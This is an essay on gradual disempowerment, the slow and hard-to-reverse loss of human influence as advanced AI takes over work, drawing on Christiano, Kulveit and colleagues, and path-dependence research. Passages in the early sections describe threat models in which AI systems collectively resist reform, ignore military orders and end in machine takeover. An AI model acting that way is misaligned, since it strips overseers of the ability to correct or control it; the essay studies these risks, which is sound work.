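# Slow social change from advanced AI that is recognised only when it is hard to reverse

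## The argument and its premises

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that its largest consequences may be gradual shifts in who holds power, what people live for and how they understand themselves, and that a society may recognise these shifts only when they are very hard to reverse. They are writing about advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work that employers and others now pay or rely on people to do. They disagree about how likely this outcome is and how bad it would be.

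Three invented cases illustrate the worry. An insurance office has a backlog of claims, so its manager lets an AI system draft the letters and later settle the small claims. After two good years, the manager stops hiring the trainees who used to learn the trade by handling small claims. Teachers at a school spend their Sundays marking essays, so they hand the marking to an AI system. Parents like the quicker feedback, and before long the same system tutors the pupils and plans the lessons. A ministry receives forty thousand replies to a public consultation and has six people to read them. It buys an AI system to summarise the replies, later one to draft the minister's answer, and later still one to propose the policy.

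Each decision is sensible, and most of the people it affects are pleased. Ten years later, the town has no one left who can judge a difficult claim, and no human reads citizens' letters, though nobody chose either outcome. Undoing this would mean training new staff with no experienced staff to teach them, while rival offices use AI to work faster and more cheaply.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to tackle pressing problems, tells a similar story about companies and governments. The first leaders to adopt AI benefit, so their competitors adopt it too. Later, a company's share price falls after its board overrules its AI, and officials do not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. Signs that the systems have drifted away from what is good for people appear only after that.

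Stories like these can be generalised into an argument with five premises. Here, "slow change" means change that happens in small steps, without any single event to mark it.

1. Societies recognise slow change late. General understanding arrives only after most of the change has happened, even if individuals gave warning earlier.
2. The change hardens in the meantime. Skills lapse, budgets and laws adapt, and the course becomes steadily more costly to leave, until perhaps nobody able to leave it will pay the price.
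3. Advanced AI can bring about slow change in power, in people's sense of purpose and in their identity and values.
4. The usual means of correction, such as elections, markets, courts and strikes, may fail, partly because they work best where institutions need people.
5. The result may outweigh AI's more visible effects, including the accidents, crimes and layoffs that make the news.

The argument depends on both of the first two premises. If people noticed early, they could turn back before the cost rose, and if the cost never rose, noticing late would do little harm. The fifth premise is a comparison and could be false even if the other four were true, in which case the problem would be real but smaller than some others. The word "may" makes the conclusion a claim about risk, and a risk needs some estimate of its size before anyone can rank it. 80,000 Hours wants more people working on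 the idea but says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

### Where the argument comes from

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the argument an influential early form in *What failure looks like*, a blog post of March 2019 that sets aside the familiar picture of a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise. The first half argues that trial and error works well for goals whose success can soon be measured, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice. It works badly for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because success is hard to measure. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal. Police would reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and investors would grow richer on paper while losing effective control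 over what they owned.

For a while people would notice each gap between the measure and what they wanted, and fix the measure. As the systems grew more complex, the fixes would become too hard for human reasoning, and people would rely on more trial and error aimed at another measurable target. Eventually, millions of systems, each pursuing something simple, would together resist large reforms. Christiano thought "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure. People really would be getting richer, educated people would sincerely disagree, and any state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

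This already covers most of premises 1, 2 and 4, and Christiano said that none of the concerns was new. But the post describes what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its users want. In the comments, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the danger survives such a success. Their title has become the usual name for the loss of human influence over economy, state and culture as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. They make six claims:

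- Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing about them guarantees it.
- Two things keep them in line: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and their reliance on human labour and thought.
- As AI takes over the labour and thought, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
- Where institutions already reward harmful conduct, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people did.
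- Drift in one system feeds drift in the others, as when a company turns its wealth into influence over regulation.
- If the systems drift together, people probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps to the point where they cannot sustain themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, and especially on influence through dependence, which people have because institutions need their work, taxes, military service or consent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the importance of this influence is hard to see because nobody has ever lived without it. That is a fair explanation of why the point sounds odd at first. It is also a reason for caution, because it means nobody has observed what happens when the dependence ends, and the argument has to rely on partial cases.

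The first claim needs more defence than it gets. 80,000 Hours offers some in a note, arguing that humanity has multiplied, grown richer and come to live longer despite wars and pollution, which suggests that its institutions serve it on balance. A reader who thinks those institutions already serve a minority will reject this premise, and will conclude either that AI removes less that is worth keeping or that it removes the last check on an already bad arrangement.

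The six claims are narrower than the five premises because they concern influence far more than purpose. Their conclusion is stronger, since they end in what Kulveit and colleagues call an existential catastrophe, an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. The five premises could hold under relative disempowerment, a much milder outcome in which people lose their share of influence but stay well off. Absolute disempowerment, in which they lose even the means to meet basic needs, is the extreme case. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the subject in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026).

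### What "slow" means

Slow change may take years or centuries. It is slow only compared with a coup or an explosion, which happens on a date that people remember.

AI can progress quickly while society changes slowly, because models improve faster than people adopt them, and the social consequences take longer still. A company can release a much stronger model in a morning, but the insurance office needs a budget round to buy it. It then takes several years without trainees before the shortage of experienced staff starts to cause problems, and longer before a serious case exposes the shortage. Rapid progress can also make the change harder to recognise. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to develop faster than regulators can adapt. They also expect people to need time to understand new risks, while AI keeps changing the culture they rely on to understand them.

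Slow change may not leave much time to react. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in a comment on Christiano's post that the intermediate state is unstable. Shulman argued that if people have fairly well aligned AI, they will immediately use it to align AI better and to undo harms such as manipulation by click-maximising social media. If they have already lost the power to undo things, he argued, the loss will continue until it is nearly total. Christiano accepted much of this and said the period might look brief to an onlooker, with perhaps about a year before an outright takeover by machines. He replied that this period still matters most because it contains the last chances to act.

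Shulman's objection works well against the 2019 version, in which AI pursues the wrong targets, but less well against the version by Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI systems do as they are told. In that version, reversal depends on whether the people with the power to reverse the change want to, and those running an office that saves money by using AI do not. Christiano had described a later stage of the same difficulty in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, in which people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers and cannot roll the change back, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, human or not, would oppose it.

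### What slow change is not

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment can happen without a plot, as individuals and institutions respond to local incentives, even if every AI system follows its instructions. In a sudden takeover, by contrast, AI systems with aims of their own outmanoeuvre the people in charge.

Unlike slow social change, accidents and misuse also leave a wreck, a victim or a culprit, which gives investigators somewhere to begin. An inquiry into the insurance office, the school and the ministry would find a series of reasonable purchases.

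Ordinary disruption is hard to tell apart from slow change that becomes hard to reverse. In ordinary disruption, a mill closes, its weavers suffer, and over the following years they or their children find other work and regain their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI might break this pattern. Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, which left people free to move to more complex ones. AI may come to compete across nearly all cognitive work, leaving few places to move to. In the first years, though, temporary and lasting disruption can produce the same closures and complaints, so anyone who claims to know at that stage which kind is under way is relying on a theory of what AI will be able to do.

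Slow change can also end in a sudden event. In the second half of his post, Christiano imagines a society so dependent on automated systems that a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures it cannot recover from. He also imagines a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored.

### AI at the end of 2026

The strongest AI models now write software, analyse data and carry out long tasks as agents, with a person checking the result. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users in November 2026, up 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). OpenAI had announced its first billion in July, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. In the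 US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, the share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with 250 or more staff it was 40.7%, as Willison (2026) calculated from the October data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data from around the turn of the year, found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Surveys with other samples and questions give much higher totals. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

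The reported effects are smaller still. Nine in ten of those executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. In the Census survey for the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment. Tabarrok (2026) summed up this result as "so far, so good" in *AI and Employment*.

These figures are fair evidence against the claim that the shift is well advanced. They are weaker evidence against the argument itself, which predicts little visible change at first. But we would also see little change if the argument were wrong, so its supporters cannot cite this as evidence for it. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect larger but still modest changes at their own firms over the next three years, with productivity up 1.4% and employment down 0.7%. For now, most American businesses could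 probably still drop AI without much difficulty, so if the hardening in premise 2 does happen, most of it is still to come.

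## Why slow change is noticed late

The first premise is that societies recognise slow change late. There are four kinds of recognition, and they can come decades apart:

- prediction, when somebody warns that the change is coming
- data, when measurements show that it is happening
- belief, when most people accept that it is happening
- action, when institutions respond to it

In the United States, public recognition that smoking causes lung cancer lagged decades behind the evidence. In the early 1950s, several well-publicised studies linked cigarettes to lung cancer and heart disease, yet governments passed few rules on tobacco that decade, according to *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion*. When the polling company Gallup asked Americans in 1954 whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, 41% said yes, 31% said no and 26% did not know. The share saying yes reached half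 in the 1960s and seven in ten in the 1970s, and Gallup first recorded nine in ten in 1999. The proportion of Americans who smoked did not begin to fall steadily until after 1972.

Other hazards had longer delays. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896 and the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898. *The Precautionary Principle*, from the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group, estimates that asbestos will have killed 500,000 people in six West European countries by 2029. In a second volume in 2013, the agency said that decision-makers in the cases in the first volume had often ignored clear evidence of harm.

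The agency chose hazards that had turned out to be real, so its cases cannot show how often early warnings are false or how often governments act in time. They do show that predictions and data can exist for decades without anyone acting on them. The cases also involve deaths and diseases, which doctors can count, while a town's loss of the ability to judge a difficult insurance claim is much harder to measure.

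### Shifting baselines

One cause of delay is the shifting baseline, the habit of judging the present against a recent past that had already changed. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described it in a 1995 article. Fisheries scientists tended to treat the stocks they saw at the start of their careers as normal. The next generation started with fewer fish and treated that as normal, so each generation saw only its own part of the loss. Pauly (2016) illustrated this in *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries* with photographs of trophy fish from Key West, Florida, taken in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The fish get smaller, but Pauly's caption describes the people holding them in the 1980s as "still happy and proud".

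In Pauly's account, the baseline shifts as one generation replaces another. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues found in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019) that the same people's baseline for weather can also shift within a few years. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted the posts that mentioned the weather in each county each week. They then compared each week's temperature with the county's average for that week in 1981–1990. Temperatures had drifted further from that average in some counties than in others, so they could estimate how people respond to unusual weather after years of it.

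In the coldest quarter of the sample, a week 3°C colder than the old average at first prompted extra posts about the weather, but no longer did after about five years of such weeks. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier, giving more weight to the more recent of those years. The effect faded even faster for hot, humid weeks, though that estimate is less precise.

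People might have stopped commenting on extreme temperatures because they had adapted, perhaps by buying warmer coats. To test this, Moore and colleagues gauged people's mood from the positive and negative language in posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened mood after five to ten years of exposure. If the same holds for social change, a lack of complaint is poor evidence that people have adapted to it.

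The study has limits as evidence for the premise. Posts show what people find worth mentioning rather than what they believe. The researchers also suggest that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures. And weather stations have kept records, so nobody has to rely on memory to know that the climate is warming. A shifting baseline does the most damage without such records, and the insurance office in the earlier example has little reason to record how many of its staff could settle a hard claim without help.

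The form of a record also affects how much change people see in it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested whether people see more change in yes-or-no data than in a gradual curve. They recruited 799 people online and kept 766 after excluding those who failed an attention check or barely looked at the graph. Everyone read about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph showing whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the graphs so the trends were equally strong.

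People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The difference is 0.40 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to moderate. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen any temperatures. The gap in impact ratings remained when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature graph. It also appeared with data from five real lakes, where the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

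A further experiment with 392 people suggested why. The underlying change was steady in both sets of data, but 73% of those shown whether a lake froze each winter said the data contained a point of marked change, against 56% of those shown temperatures. Temperatures vary a lot from year to year, so a viewer can put a small rise down to ordinary variation. A lake either freezes or doesn't, so several unfrozen winters together look like a sudden break.

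These results give the premise only modest support. The group that saw the gradual curve still gave an average rating of 6.6, so they did notice the change. They also saw eighty years of data on one screen, whereas residents of a real town live through one winter at a time, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Still, if people notice yes-or-no changes more readily, they will notice some slow changes very late. The average experience of the insurance office's staff falls a little every year, but the answer to "can anyone here judge a difficult claim?" changes from yes to no only when the last experienced person leaves.

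### Judging each step alone

Slow change can also escape notice because people judge each step separately. Suppose managers at the ministry reject any proposal that would cut the number of letters officials read by more than 5%. They then approve twenty proposals in a row, each of which cuts the current number by 4%, and officials end up reading 44% as many letters as at the start. If the managers had compared each proposal with the original number, they would have rejected the second, which brought the total cut to nearly 8%.

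The costs of preventing a slow change are also easier to see than the costs of letting it continue. The European Environment Agency noted that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and clearly assigned, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer, more widely spread and further off. An insurance manager who keeps hiring trainees pays their wages this year. If the manager stops hiring them, the shortage of experienced staff may become a later manager's problem, or another firm's.

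Sahoo (2026) builds a theory on this kind of short-sightedness in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Visible crises take money and staff away from slow problems. Analysts who could have spotted a long-term risk move to emergency work or leave, and institutions hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive. Elections and budgets continue, but AI systems increasingly make the decisions that matter. Officials can defend each step as reasonable, and Sahoo argues that the loss of human control will be irreversible by the time it becomes visible.

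In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments adopt the usual safeguards. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about any real government. The idea that institutions may lose the people who would have noticed the problem is more useful. Researchers could check this by tracking whether the number of ministry staff working on long-term risks falls after each crisis.

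Judging steps one at a time is often sensible, though. Most small improvements are beneficial, and an office that had to forecast the total effect of every purchase would struggle to buy anything. The method fails mainly when the harm depends on how many others take the same step. One insurance office can safely stop training people as long as others continue, because it can hire the people they train. If every office stops, there are no trained people left to hire. A regulator or trade association that looks at all the offices together could foresee this, so late recognition also depends on whether anyone is responsible for tracking the combined effect.

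### Headline figures that hide a decline

People often judge how a society is doing by a few well-known figures, which can rise while something valuable declines. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the value of what a country produces, but not whether people or AI systems decide what to produce, or whether people find their work worth doing. If the ministry's AI system answers letters faster and more cheaply, the ministry's productivity figures improve even if officials no longer know what citizens are worried about.

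The world's fish catch had been falling since the late 1980s, but over-reporting by China hid the decline until Pauly and Reg Watson published corrected figures in 2001. Even accurate catch figures can mislead, because more boats can keep the catch up for a while as fish become scarcer, so finding out how many fish are left requires measuring the fish population itself.

AI could create the same problem wherever the usual figures measure output. Executives report small effects on employment and productivity, for example, but these are weak evidence of how much influence people have kept. Rising GDP usually brings real benefits, though, and the claim that it hides a decline is easy to make and hard to disprove. Anyone making that claim should say what is declining and how to measure it. Some kinds of influence can be measured, for instance by the share of welfare decisions that an official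 reviews before they take effect. A sense of purpose is harder to measure, especially if people's values change along with their circumstances.

### Collingridge's control dilemma

The best-known account of why societies respond late to technology is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It argues that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. These conditions are rarely met at the same time. Early on, people can control the technology but do not know enough about its social consequences "to warrant controlling its development" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

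Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the harm, so much else depended on cars that change had become difficult. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that by the time a technology's harms are clear, it has also gained supporters with an interest in keeping it. In response to this problem, Collingridge looked for ways to keep decisions easy to correct.

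The weaker form of the first half of Collingridge's dilemma is that people know too little early on to justify control. His stronger form is that the social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology", as quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). Croy objects that prediction comes in degrees. People could foresee the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the petrol car in 1908, because by 1990 they had decades of experience with cars.

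Croy's objection defeats the stronger form but not the weaker one. Someone in 1908 might have guessed that millions of cars would pollute the air and still have lacked the evidence to justify limiting them. People who warn about AI are in a similar position. If a school refused to use an AI tutor because of a guess about how it might affect teaching in fifteen years, it would be giving up a benefit that parents can see now.

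The dilemma also assumes that the consequences eventually become apparent. Smog made some of the consequences of cars hard to miss. If people get used to a change, judge its steps separately and watch the wrong figures, they may notice its consequences much later than they could have.

The opposite mistake is to act too soon. In a 2025 essay, the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argued that early regulation will almost certainly target the wrong things, because the most important effects of a deep social change tend to appear indirectly. It looked for three signs of such a change: reversals of basic assumptions about society, new daily rhythms for most people, and a new role for the state. It concluded that AI had not yet caused a structural transformation and recommended patience. But these signs appear when a transformation is well under way, so a society that waits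 for them will probably recognise it late. Patience is good advice only if changing course stays reasonably easy in the meantime.

### Is it true that people will see it only in retrospect?

AI's slow effects are already a common topic, from Christiano's 2019 post to the CBS News coverage in 2026. Many people who lived through the Industrial Revolution did not know they were in one, but people today have been reading about an AI revolution for years. Even Sahoo, who says the change would be invisible because it would be gradual, describes it in detail in advance. The claim that society can recognise the change only in retrospect is therefore too strong.

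But people can discuss a change and still misjudge it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast, bolder than most, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other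 important open problems.

Forecasts about society did better. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. But some of the boldest forecasts predicted social effects that did not happen. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the most prominent predictions, had graded five by September and judged four wrong. These four included predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only correct one was about ability, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are weak evidence, but they fit Todd's finding that AI's abilities have grown faster than expected while its economic effects have remained small.

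This record suggests that people often have less time than they think before a capability arrives, but also that they have good reason to doubt dramatic claims about what will follow. The company leaders whose forecasts of AI progress came closest have a financial interest in making AI sound powerful, so a sensible listener may discount what they say. An article from March 2025 argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Todd recalls that many readers dismissed it as company hype, but its forecasts turned out to be too cautious.

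The forecasting record is much weaker evidence about slow social change. It covers 18 months, while these changes may take decades. Forecasters can check a prediction about a benchmark score by looking up the result, but they have no agreed way to check whether people have lost influence over their government. A good record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that anyone would notice that loss.

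Slow social change from AI has already been predicted, and people may readily believe that it will happen. But they may not believe that AI has already changed their own school or ministry, or know by how much. There is good data on AI use and employment, but much less on who really makes decisions and what abilities people are losing.

Action is the kind of recognition most likely to come late, because institutions usually need evidence of a specific harm before they accept measures with definite drawbacks. The smoking case suggests that they may take years to act even on good evidence, and with AI the evidence may be missing. The first premise is most plausible in a weaker form, in which a society may see a slow change coming and argue about it for years, yet find out how far it has gone only after most of it has happened.

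## How a course becomes costly to leave

The second premise is that a course hardens, becoming steadily more difficult to leave, before people recognise where it leads. Hardening can end in lock-in, the state in which leaving is so difficult that no one who could leave is willing to. Economists and political scientists study both as forms of path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on early and sometimes accidental steps. They broadly agree that path dependence is common, but disagree about how often it leaves people stuck with a worse outcome than they could have had.

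### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who was building a typewriter in the late 1860s. The metal bars that printed the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

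At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival typewriters had a more sensible keyboard and no typebars to jam. In the late 1880s, touch typing arrived, and instructors taught it on Remington's QWERTY layout. An office with QWERTY machines could choose from more trained typists, and a typist who knew QWERTY could work in more offices. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

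David gives three reasons why the QWERTY layout stuck. The keyboard had to match what typists had learned, the whole system became cheaper to use as more people joined it, and typists could not easily undo their training. By the 1890s, it was cheaper for manufacturers to change their keyboards than for typists to retrain, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

David also called QWERTY "the wrong system". August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments in which its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, describes flaws in the Navy's report, which they had tracked down. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while eighteen who took more training on QWERTY gained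 28%. But the Navy measured the two groups differently, and one difference cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself. In 1956, the US government tried the Dvorak keyboard again and decided within months to keep QWERTY, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. *Path Dependence*, a survey of the dispute by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, reports estimates of the Dvorak layout's advantage that range from 2% to about 10%. Puffert accepts that history left people with a slightly worse keyboard and that switching would cost more than it gained. The case therefore shows how a standard can persist, but it is poor evidence that this does serious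 harm.

### Arthur's model of adoption

Hardening does not require anyone to choose foolishly. The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed this with a model that became well known after a journal published a version in 1989. Users arrive one at a time, and each chooses between technologies A and B for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them. With some simple illustrative numbers, the values are:

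| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer A | 10 + earlier adopters of A | 6 + earlier adopters of B |
| Users who prefer B | 6 + earlier adopters of A | 10 + earlier adopters of B |

At first, everyone follows their own preference. Suppose A then gets five adopters ahead, with 12 to B's 7. To someone who prefers B, A is now worth 6 + 12 = 18 and B is worth 10 + 7 = 17, so that person chooses A as well. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. (At a lead of four, the two are worth the same to this user, who can be assumed to stick with B.)

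Until one technology leads by five adopters, each new adopter is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. The square of the lead therefore rises by an average of one with each adopter. From a lead of 2, for example, the next lead is 1 or 3, whose squares average 5, one more than the square of 2. The process ends when the square reaches 25, which takes an average of 25 adopters.

Chance decides which of the two technologies wins. Each starts with a 50% probability of winning. If the first user happens to prefer A, A's probability rises to 60%, and with a lead of three users it is 80%. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take over, but not which. If earlier adopters did not make a technology more valuable to later ones, early luck would hardly matter and each technology would end up with about half the users.

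The model also shows why a remedy that works early can fail later. When A leads by five, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 to each new user of B would be enough for people who prefer B to choose it. After twenty more people adopt A, its lead is 25 and the subsidy would have to be more than 21.

These results assume that every new adopter keeps adding value to a technology. Arthur notes that if the gains from wider use level off, both technologies can survive. An insurance office with human claims handlers might therefore survive alongside automated rivals if new adopters eventually stop making the AI system more attractive.

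### Do markets get stuck with something worse?

In the example above, neither technology is better for everyone, so it is hard to call either outcome a mistake. Arthur also described a case in which the outcome is a mistake. Everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 4, but A gains 1 in value for every ten people who adopt it, while B gains 3. Each new user chooses A because it is worth more at that moment. After 90 people have adopted A, it is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it instead.

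Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reply that anyone who foresaw this could make money by preventing it. The owner of B could sell it at a loss to the first users and recover the loss later, once B had become more valuable. Getting stuck with A would be an avoidable mistake only if somebody knew, or could have found out, that B was better and yet nobody managed to profit from that.

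They also accept that a lasting choice is often harmless, and that one often turns out badly in a way nobody could have known. They doubt that markets often make mistakes that people could have avoided at an acceptable cost, or could still correct. A 2009 laboratory experiment supports them. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

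The strongest counterexample in Puffert's survey is Britain's railways, which hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Scott, whose research Puffert summarises, estimated that replacing the wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24%. But coal mines and other firms owned many of the wagons, and regulations made the railways either carry them or pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until a large share of the old wagons had gone. They replaced the wagons only after the government had nationalised the railways and the mines. Van Vleck had defended the wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries. Puffert thinks the case appears to meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test for an avoidable mistake, but is not certain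 because Scott did not examine whether the benefits would have justified the cost of changing the rules.

The critics make the stronger case about how often markets make avoidable mistakes, but the second premise doesn't depend on such mistakes being common. It can hold if people commit to a course without knowing where it leads and find out once it has become hard to leave. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this happens often, but they don't call the result inefficient, because people did the best they could with what they knew. That is a reasonable way to judge a market, but the people who live with the result may still be badly off.

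Liebowitz and Margolis draw their evidence from private markets, and they write in their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* (1998) that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Much of the worry about AI concerns nonmarket institutions such as ministries, schools and courts.

### Why politics hardens more readily than markets

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that the forces that correct mistakes in markets are much weaker in politics. "Increasing returns" means that each step along a path makes the next one more attractive, as each adoption does in Arthur's model. Pierson gives four reasons to expect this in politics.

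One reason a society's course is hard to change is that people can achieve little in politics alone. An employee with a bad boss can look for another job, but a citizen who dislikes a law has to persuade many others to act. Few people will join a new party unless they expect others to join, so existing parties have a large advantage. Another reason is that laws and institutions bind everyone, including those who object, and people build their skills and careers around them.

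Political power can also be used to gain more of it. A group that wins control can change the rules in its own favour, and its opponents may stop resisting. Pierson observes that this makes inequalities of power larger, and also harder to see because there are fewer open fights. If so, the process that makes a course harder to reverse can also delay recognition of it, which would link the first two premises more closely than the basic argument suggests.

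It is hard to tell how well a political system is working. A firm with a bad product soon sees its sales fall, but a ministry has no comparable signal, and years may pass between a decision and its effects. People tend to keep information that fits their existing view of politics and ignore the rest, so a mistaken view can last a long time.

Pierson argues that a political course is also harder to reverse once taken. A failing ministry rarely has a competitor waiting to replace it. The designers of constitutions and other rules often make them hard to change, either to bind their successors or to make their own promises believable. Politicians also think about the next election. In 1981, an adviser urged David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of the US pension system. Stockman did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem"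 in 2010. A minister who wanted to rehire people to read citizens' letters would face the same difficulty.

Pierson's case is mostly theoretical, and some of the evidence is mixed. One example is Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled a large share of the population, usually more than 1%. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least 50 years, which shows that organisations can last a long time. But only ten were still above it a century or more after their founding, so even durable organisations often decline.

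Governments can also make everyone switch at once, which is hard to do through markets. Pierson's example is Britain's move to the metric system. Pierson thinks such cases are limited, because the cost of switching was fairly low and the main problem was coordination. When switching is itself expensive, a government's power to give orders helps much less.

### Five sources of hardening

Several different things can make a course costly to leave, and they respond to different remedies. The first four AI examples below are invented.

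Sunk investment is money and effort that people have already spent. Economists usually advise ignoring it, because nobody can get it back. Pierson objects that the term is misleading here, since the old investment goes on producing benefits, while an alternative may need a great deal of new spending before it produces any. If the ministry has rebuilt its forms, job descriptions and procedures around an AI system that summarises letters, it would have to redesign them to go back, while still answering letters. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares an organisation's codes and channels of information to long-lasting equipment, and the ministry's would be part of its investment. But as Puffert notes, the durability of equipment can by itself hold people to a course only until the equipment wears out.

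Coordination problems arise when people would lose by leaving a course on their own, even if they would gain by leaving it together. Puffert mentions farmers who would like to control pests with predatory insects but can't, because pesticide drifts in from their neighbours' fields. Suppose that insurers and garages both use AI agents to agree repair costs within seconds. An insurer that went back to human negotiators would be slower than its rivals, and the garages might no longer employ anyone for its negotiators to talk to. A law that required every insurer and garage to switch back at once could solve this, as long as people who could do the job were still available.

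Lost skill is harder to restore by law. Suppose an insurance office needs 27 people who can judge difficult claims, and each experienced person can train two others in five years. If nine experienced people remain when the office decides to change course, it can have 27 in five years. If only one remains, reaching 27 will take fifteen years, assuming that nobody retires. If none remain, the office has to find teachers elsewhere, and there may be none if other offices have lost theirs too. More money would help only by speeding up training or attracting people who have left the trade.

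Alternatives can also disappear or stop improving. If most schools rely on AI tutors, publishers may stop updating their textbooks, and a school that wants to drop its AI tutor will have little to replace it with. Comparisons become less fair over time, because only one option has had years of improvement. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have matched petrol cars if engineers had kept developing them. On a much larger scale, populations grew after people took up farming, until foraging could no longer feed everyone.

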